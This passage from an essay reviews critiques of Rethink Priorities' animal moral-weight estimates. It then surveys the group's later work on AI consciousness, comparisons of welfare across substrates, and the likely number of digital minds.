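This question of range and resolution has since become a serious problem for the project's evidence. In the 2024 book, Schukraft and his co-authors expected intensity to increase with the complexity of the choices an animal faces, which is closer to the reader's proposal than to his own reply. *The acuity problem*, an August 2026 essay, objects that complex choices require more levels of feeling, but not necessarily stronger ones. Its example is an ant with two levels of pain. Mild hunger and the fear of drowning are both at level 1, so a hungry ant may risk drowning for a leaf. Evolution could add a level 1.5 between the two levels,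 or it could move the fear of drowning up to level 2 and create a level 3 for starvation. Both changes help the ant choose well, but only the second makes its worst pain worse. Shriver had raised the same possibility, drawing on an unpublished draft by Henry Shevlin, and saw no particular reason to expect a wider range rather than finer resolution.

There are some reasons to expect range and resolution to go together. Alonso and Schuck-Paim argued in 2025 that intense pain probably requires a more demanding biology, and that excessive pain could distract an animal from its other needs. Both points would favour mild pain in simple animals. *The acuity problem* replies that nobody knows whether strong feelings use more energy than subtle ones, and that excessive pain may do no harm in an emergency. Even if range and resolution are linked, we don't know whether the link is proportional, logarithmic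 or something else.

The objection matters for close decisions, although it doesn't imply that the project's estimates are too high or too low. According to the essay's calculation, which uses assumptions from Clatterbuck's 2025 work, someone maximising expected value should help farmed insects before chickens if a chicken's welfare range is less than about 8.5 times an insect's. The project's median for a chicken is about five times its median for a bee, while the chicken figure in ACE's spreadsheet is about 200 times the silkworm figure. Both ratios also reflect doubts about sentience, but they fall on opposite sides of the threshold, so using different estimates could easily change the answer.

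### Did the project favour animals?

Nick Laing, who runs a human welfare organisation, made this charge during a 2024 online debate about animal welfare and global health. In *Is RP’s Moral Weights Project too animal friendly?*, he identified four choices that favoured animals and estimated how much three of them might have raised the results. He didn't argue that any of the choices was wrong.

| Choice | Laing's estimate of its effect |
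|---|---|
| A team sympathetic to animals | Unclear |
| Assuming hedonism | 1.5 to 10 times |
| Giving little weight to neuron counts | 1.5 to 5 times |
| Not discounting animals' behaviour | 2 to 10 times |

He thought these choices together might have raised the medians by a factor of 5 to 500. Fischer replied that the choices should be judged on whether they were mistaken, not on whether someone can describe them as friendly to animals.

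Laing couldn't find anyone on the team who had publicly doubted that animals have high moral weight. Fischer admits that he isn't above motivated reasoning after 12 years of work on animal issues, but adds that he has often criticised pro-animal arguments. He asked for a reason to think that a different team would conclude that chickens feel pain much less intensely than humans. The obvious way to find out is to have a different team try, as Laing proposed in 2025 in *Someone should commission new moral weights work in the next year*. Laing wanted the new researchers to start almost from scratch.

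Laing objected to the project's suggestion that even a tenfold effect from assuming hedonism might not matter in practice. A factor that looks tolerable alone can matter a great deal when combined with others. Fischer answered that people who think pleasure and pain are only part of welfare should take the figures as a baseline and adjust them. That is reasonable advice, but many people who cite the medians don't make the adjustment.

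On neuron counts, Fischer replied that even a 20% chance of animals having a welfare range of zero would lower an average by only about 20%. By the same reasoning, neuron counts would need about 80% of the weight to cut the estimate for chickens to a fifth, as Laing's upper figure requires. This is correct for an ordinary average of the models, but one could choose a different kind of average. The ordinary average of the chicken estimate (0.332) and the neuron-count figure (0.0026) is 0.167. Their geometric mean, which treats a tenfold difference the same in either direction, is 0.029.

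A commenter raised a related worry that the weights in the 2024 book seemed close to arbitrary. Suppose we ask seven-year-olds how gravity weakens with distance. If 60% choose the second power, 20% the twentieth and 20% the two-hundredth, the average exponent is 45.2, but the right conclusion is that the children don't know.

Laing's objection to the scoring of behaviour is the hardest to answer. A pig that shows anxiety-like behaviour gets the same score for it as a human, although human anxiety may be more intense. Laing also cited Phil Trammell's suggestion that human experiences may be larger than a fly's even if they are equally intense. Equal scoring matters because the median is close to the share of traits an animal has, multiplied by its probability of sentience. Fischer asked for a principled way of discounting behaviour, since people would otherwise follow their biases. Laing had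 no such method and admitted that his figure of 2 to 10 was a guess. But applying no discount is also an assumption, and it needs as much justification as any discount would.

Fischer also pointed to choices that went against animals. The project gave no credit for abilities that humans lack, such as sensing magnetic fields, and it counted missing evidence as a no. It also included neurophysiological measures that the team thought implied implausibly large differences between species. Laing doubted that any of these would change the results by more than a factor of two, but three factors of two multiply to eight, more than the lower end of his range. His multipliers may also overlap. He noted that giving neuron counts more weight might make a separate discount for behaviour unnecessary.

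Some people may object to the results simply because they find them absurd. Rethink Priorities' *Don't Balk at Animal-friendly Results* argues that even a finding that chickens and humans have equal welfare ranges wouldn't by itself justify rejecting hedonism or the use of proxies. The results also seem absurd partly because people misread the medians as the value of whole lives, as a summary such as "14 bees = 1 human," in *Two critiques of Rethink Priorities' Moral Weights project*, can lead them to do.

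Even a large cut to the welfare ranges may not change some decisions. One commenter used multipliers from an earlier version of Laing's critique, which was harsher on neuron counts, to cut the ranges to 0.26% of their published values. Corporate campaigns for chickens still came out 3.9 times as cost-effective as the top charities of GiveWell, which evaluates global health programmes. But that result depends on the commenter's estimate that the campaigns were about 1,500 times as cost-effective before the cut.

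### Is there an answer to find?

Welfare scientists can measure how strongly an animal responds to good and bad conditions, but an animal that responds strongly may feel a great deal or may just express weak feelings strongly. In *The problem of interspecies welfare comparisons*, the philosopher Heather Browning illustrates this with invented scores for two otters she used to look after. When they get crayfish, Paddy scores 200 on a combined measure of calls and heart rate, and Sneezy scores 100. Across all conditions, Paddy's scores range from 15 to 350 and Sneezy's from 2 to 180. These scores are consistent with Paddy enjoying the crayfish twice as much, if the otters express their feelings in the same way. They are also consistent with the otters enjoying it equally, if they have the same range of feelings but express them differently, because each otter's crayfish score is about 55% of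 the way up its own range.

Browning argues that similar anatomy and a shared evolutionary history can justify assuming either that two animals feel alike or that they respond alike. Several independent measures can help decide between these assumptions. If Paddy outscores Sneezy on all of them, she probably feels more. This works best within a species or between close relatives. It also gives some support to Schukraft's conclusion about mammals, whose brain structures for emotion appear to have a common origin. A lion and a lungfish may differ in both what they feel and how they show it, in which case neither assumption is safe.

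The Moral Weight Project avoids comparing the size of responses by recording only whether an animal has a trait. But it has to assume that the trait is evidence of the same intensity in a shrimp as in a human. Browning thinks proxies may sometimes be the best option, but to validate one we would need to already know how intense another species' feelings are, which is what the proxy is meant to estimate.

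For such cases she suggests measuring how far each animal moves up its own scale instead of comparing absolute amounts. Under this method, a zoo that can improve the lives of ten lungfish by 20% each, or of one lion by 30%, should help the lungfish, even if a lion's best moments are three times as intense. The zoo can then decide, but its decision relies on a moral principle of equal consideration, and how much each animal feels remains an open question.

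Browning's problem concerns whether we can know how a lion's pleasure compares with a lungfish's, but there may also be no exact fact to know. One commenter on recent work about pain scales asked what it means to say that one pain is 13 times as intense as another, rather than just worse. Comparing two people's pains has some meaning because they have similar bodies and can describe their pains in the same language. A human and a chicken have less in common, and a human and a bee less still. If comparisons get their meaning from such similarities, they should become vaguer as minds differ more.

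Someone who thinks intensity is a real quantity, like temperature, can reject that premise, since two thermometers can work in different ways and still measure the same thing. Even if the premise is true, vagueness doesn't rule out every comparison. Some men are clearly bald even though no exact number of hairs separates bald men from the rest. In the same way, a pig's agony could be clearly worse than a person's mild itch even if no exact ratio between them exists. Charities could still rank options that are far apart, but there might be no correct ranking for close ones, such as helping chickens or farmed insects.

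## How much of this approach reached the work on AI systems?

If comparisons become vaguer as minds differ more, AI systems are the hardest case, because they share no body plan or ancestor with any animal. Rethink Priorities' staff have asked whether AI systems are conscious, how much welfare they could have, and how many there may be.

### Are AI systems conscious?

When Rethink Priorities announced its Digital Consciousness Project, it presented the Moral Weight Project as a similar challenge it had already overcome, and wrote that it was "eager to apply those lessons to a new challenge." It described one part of the older project, the Monte Carlo simulation. Rethink Priorities (2024) reported in a research agenda on digital welfare that the team was already building a model of the probability that current AI systems are conscious.

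The work on AI systems has more in common with the invertebrate work of 2019 than with Schukraft's 2020 series. In both cases the researchers drew up a long list of features and recorded how likely each candidate was to have them. The AI work doesn't address capacity for welfare or moral status, the subjects of the 2020 series. It is narrower than the invertebrate work in that it covers only consciousness, meaning any subjective experience at all, and not sentience.

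The team became part of a new AI Cognition Initiative at Rethink Priorities and released the Digital Consciousness Model in January 2026. Shiller, Duffy and colleagues (2026) describe the model's layers in *Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model*. The lowest layer consists of 206 indicators, which are fairly concrete properties such as being made of carbon compounds or doing well on a set of visual puzzles. The indicators are evidence for 20 broader features, such as intelligence, self-modelling and biological similarity, often through a middle layer of 70 subfeatures. The features are in turn evidence for or against consciousness.

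How much a feature matters depends on what one thinks consciousness is, so the model runs separately for each of 13 "stances". Some are scientific theories, such as global workspace theory, which links consciousness to a mechanism that makes selected information available to many specialised processes at once. Others are looser outlooks, such as the "person-like" stance, on which a system is a good candidate for consciousness if interacting with it feels like interacting with a person. For each stance, the researchers judged how much more common a feature is among conscious systems than among unconscious ones, and how rare it is among unconscious ones. Biological similarity gets the highest rating on both counts under the "biological analogy" stance but plays no part in the global workspace stance.

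The team gave every system the same prior probability of consciousness, one in six, or odds of 1 to 5. When a stance gives a feature moderate ratings on both counts, the team estimates that finding the feature multiplies the odds by about 2.4, which raises the probability to about 32%. Finding that the feature is absent multiplies the odds by about 0.55, which lowers the probability to about 10%. With the highest ratings, the probability would be about 90% if the feature is found and about 2% if it is absent.

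Sixteen experts estimated the probability that each indicator was present in language models, though only six went through the whole list. Two experts did the same for chickens. The team supplied its own answers for humans and for ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that followed fixed scripts. A program then makes hundreds of random draws from these probabilities and averages the results, much as in the Moral Weight Project. Laura Duffy worked on both projects. Unlike the older project, which counted an unknown trait as absent, the consciousness model leaves out an indicator if the experts declined to judge it.

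The last step is to average the results of the 13 stances, giving more weight to those that a separate group of 13 consciousness experts found more plausible. The table shows the median results and the factor by which the evidence changed the odds.

| System | Probability of consciousness | Change in the odds |
|---|---|---|
| Humans | 0.85 | × 28.33 |
| Chickens | 0.49 | × 4.6 |
| Language models of 2024 | 0.08 | × 0.43 |
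| ELIZA | 0.006 | × 0.05 |

(The published figures for ELIZA don't quite match, since a probability of 0.006 implies a factor of about 0.03.)

Shiller and colleagues say this table should not be read as giving language models an 8% chance of being conscious, because the result depends heavily on the prior. They chose their prior partly because it makes the differences between systems easy to see. With the same evidence, a prior of 50% would give roughly 30%, and a prior of 1% would give less than 0.5%. The philosophers Jeff Sebo and Robert Long have argued that AI systems deserve moral consideration if they have at least a 0.1% chance of being conscious, a threshold that even ELIZA would exceed if the table were taken literally.

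The team has more confidence in the direction of each change and in the order of the systems, which generally stay the same whatever the prior. But the order varies by stance. Language models score higher than chickens on the person-like stance and on "cognitive complexity" (0.57). They get only 0.02 on biological analogy, one of the stances on which chickens score highest. Anyone who gave enough weight to the first two stances would therefore rank language models above chickens. Schukraft had illustrated the same problem with the crow and the wolf. The experts who supplied the weights disagreed sharply. On a scale from 0 to 10, two gave biological analogy a 0 and three gave it a 9.

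The strength of the evidence also depends on the team's judgements. When the researchers reduced their nine-point scales to five points, the result for humans on the global workspace stance fell from about 0.80 to about 0.4, although the evidence still pointed in the same direction. The model also treats related abilities as independent, so it may count some evidence more than once. Nobody can check the results against a set of systems known to be conscious or unconscious, so the team considers whether they look sensible for humans, chickens and ELIZA. It defends the figure of 0.85 for humans partly by arguing that the model leaves out our best evidence, which is that each of us knows from the inside that we are conscious.

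Shiller, Clatterbuck and colleagues were less cautious in the launch announcement, *First-ever systematic, probabilistic benchmark of AI consciousness*, where they called the model a "comprehensive scientific framework." A reader objected that people who skimmed the announcement would draw stronger conclusions than the work supports. Schukraft gave a similar reason in 2019 for refusing to publish figures.

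The same reader asked whether an average across stances means anything if the stances disagree about what consciousness is. It does, as long as they are rival accounts of what produces the same thing, just as a doctor can average over several possible causes of a symptom. The reader's question about the survey is harder to answer. An expert might credit a language model with a trait because it has the trait, or because it can produce text that would make an observer think so. This problem affects language models far more than chickens, because language models learn to imitate people from a vast stock of human writing.

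Another commenter thought that all current theories of consciousness are too weak to move anyone far from their prior. A member of the team replied that the model could add this scepticism as a stance on which every feature is very weak evidence. That would pull the average towards the prior, but someone would still have to decide how much weight the stance deserves.

Other researchers have begun to build on the model. Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues (2026) sort theories of consciousness into five levels in *From cacophony to hierarchy*, according to whether the theories focus on behaviour, computation, physical causal structure, the living organism or the organism in its environment. They argue that these levels explain why language models score well on cognitive stances and badly on biological ones. This is weak support for the model's numbers, because a biological stance will give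 a computer program a low score almost by definition. Arvo Muñoz Morán is also an author on both projects.

The published results cover models such as GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, but not the reasoning models that came after them. In August 2026, *The Economist* used the same model and indicators for an article on consciousness in language models, with newer data and a calibration process from a forthcoming version.

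### How much could an AI system's welfare amount to?

Even if we knew that an AI system was conscious, we wouldn't know how much was at stake for it. Bob Fischer and Jeff Sebo have written a paper on this problem, which they call comparing welfare across substrates. A substrate is the material a mind runs on, such as carbon-based cells or silicon chips. They imagine a virtual human with a severed virtual artery and an ordinary human with a papercut. If there is a real chance that the virtual human is suffering, we need some way to compare their welfare.

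They explain the usual method with an elephant and an ant. Suppose that all welfare lies on a scale from −1 to 1, and that the elephant's welfare can run from −0.9 to 0.9 but the ant's only from −0.009 to 0.009. The elephant is 10% as badly off as it can be, and the ant is 50% as badly off as it can be:

elephant: 10% of −0.9 = −0.09

ant: 50% of −0.009 = −0.0045

The elephant is 20 times worse off, even though the ant is closer to its own worst state. The Moral Weight Project used the same reasoning to convert a hen's gain into human terms.

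For an AI system, the approach fails when we try to fix the ends of the range. We can use proxies for the elephant and the ant, and assume that the proxies work in roughly the same way in both, because both animals have nervous systems and a common evolutionary history. If a computer program has feelings, they have a different origin, and perhaps a different structure and function. The same amount of information processing might then go with much stronger or much weaker feelings than it does in an animal. This problem also affects the project's proxies. A program might pass a test of reversal learning because its developers trained it to, and we would then learn little from the result about how intensely the program can feel.

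Fischer and Sebo nevertheless give four reasons for hope. One is that researchers found enough common ground to make useful comparisons of welfare between people and between species, although some experts had thought each kind of comparison impossible. But in both cases the common ground was largely biological, and AI systems don't share that biology. The comparisons between species are also still disputed.

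Rough comparisons may also be enough. If we can save either an elephant or an ant from a burning house, we don't need exact figures. In some cases we may only need to know whether a policy makes each party's experiences good or bad, not how intense they are. But the elephant is an easy choice because we already have some idea of how it compares with an ant. We might not know which of the two an AI system resembles.

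Their third reason is that AI systems, unlike ants, may one day be able to tell us about their experiences. The authors accept that there is little reason to trust such reports now, but they think research on AI safety and on the inner workings of models could change that. Even an honest report might not solve the problem. If a system rated its pain at 8 out of 10, we would still need to know how its 10 compares with ours.

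Welfare may not consist only of experiences. If it depends on satisfied desires or on a list of objective goods, we might be able to observe part of an AI system's welfare directly. Schukraft's original plan, which did not rely on a single theory of welfare, would be more useful here than the Moral Weight Project's assumption of hedonism.

Fischer and Sebo think that welfare is probably a matter of experience, which is the view on which the comparison is most likely to fail. The experiences of silicon-based minds might differ so much in kind from those of animals that the two have no common scale, even in principle. This is more pessimistic than the argument that comparisons become vague, since a vague scale can still separate extreme cases. They still recommend the research, because so many lives could depend on it that even a low chance of success makes it worthwhile.

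The Digital Consciousness team has not tried to estimate the welfare ranges of AI systems. When a reader asked whether it would, a team member replied, "Not at the moment. Consciousness is tricky enough as it is." The team member thought it might be easier to rule out good and bad feelings. If such feelings require a system to assign weights to its options, and inspection shows that a program makes decisions in some other way, the program doesn't have them. A reader raised the question of welfare again when the model came out in 2026. The reply called it an important caveat but mentioned no plans, and the future work that Shiller and colleagues list doesn't include welfare ranges either.

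The reader's own calculation shows why the gap matters. A thousand sentient AI systems for every person would be about 8 trillion. If insects and other land arthropods are as likely to be sentient as Rethink Priorities thought silkworms were, the expected number of sentient ones is about 10,000 times larger. AI systems would then matter more in total only if each had a far wider welfare range. In its agenda, Rethink Priorities likens a trade-off among AI systems to the choice between helping humans and helping invertebrates, because simple programs built for one task are less likely to have welfare than general ones but may be far more numerous.

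### How many may there be?

In *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds*, Shiller (2026) predicts that there could be hundreds of millions of digital minds by the early 2030s and billions by 2050, with a margin of error of several orders of magnitude. He bases this on likely demand for products such as virtual friends and on the supply of computer chips. He defines digital minds by how they appear, including whether they seem to have stable goals and a consistent personality, so his figures are not estimates of how many systems would be conscious. He also counts roles rather than machines, so a single model that serves as a virtual friend to a hundred people would count as a hundred minds.

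### Is there a direct link to Schukraft?

The published credits don't show a link between Schukraft's approach and the consciousness model. In their report on the model, Shiller and colleagues thank Fischer, among others, but don't mention Schukraft in the acknowledgements or the references. The references also include nothing from the Moral Weight Project or the 2019 invertebrate project, even though the design of the invertebrate table allowed for machines. Shiller and colleagues cite work by Patrick Butlin, Robert Long and colleagues for the idea of deriving indicators from several theories of consciousness. The model's resemblance to Schukraft's method is therefore weak evidence that he influenced it.

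Fischer and Sebo's paper is more closely connected to Schukraft's work. They don't thank him, but they cite Fischer's 2024 book as an example of using proxies to compare species, and Schukraft helped write three of its chapters. They also ask where an individual's best and worst states lie, a question he asked about animals in 2020. On this evidence, his influence on the AI work was indirect and came through the Moral Weight Project.
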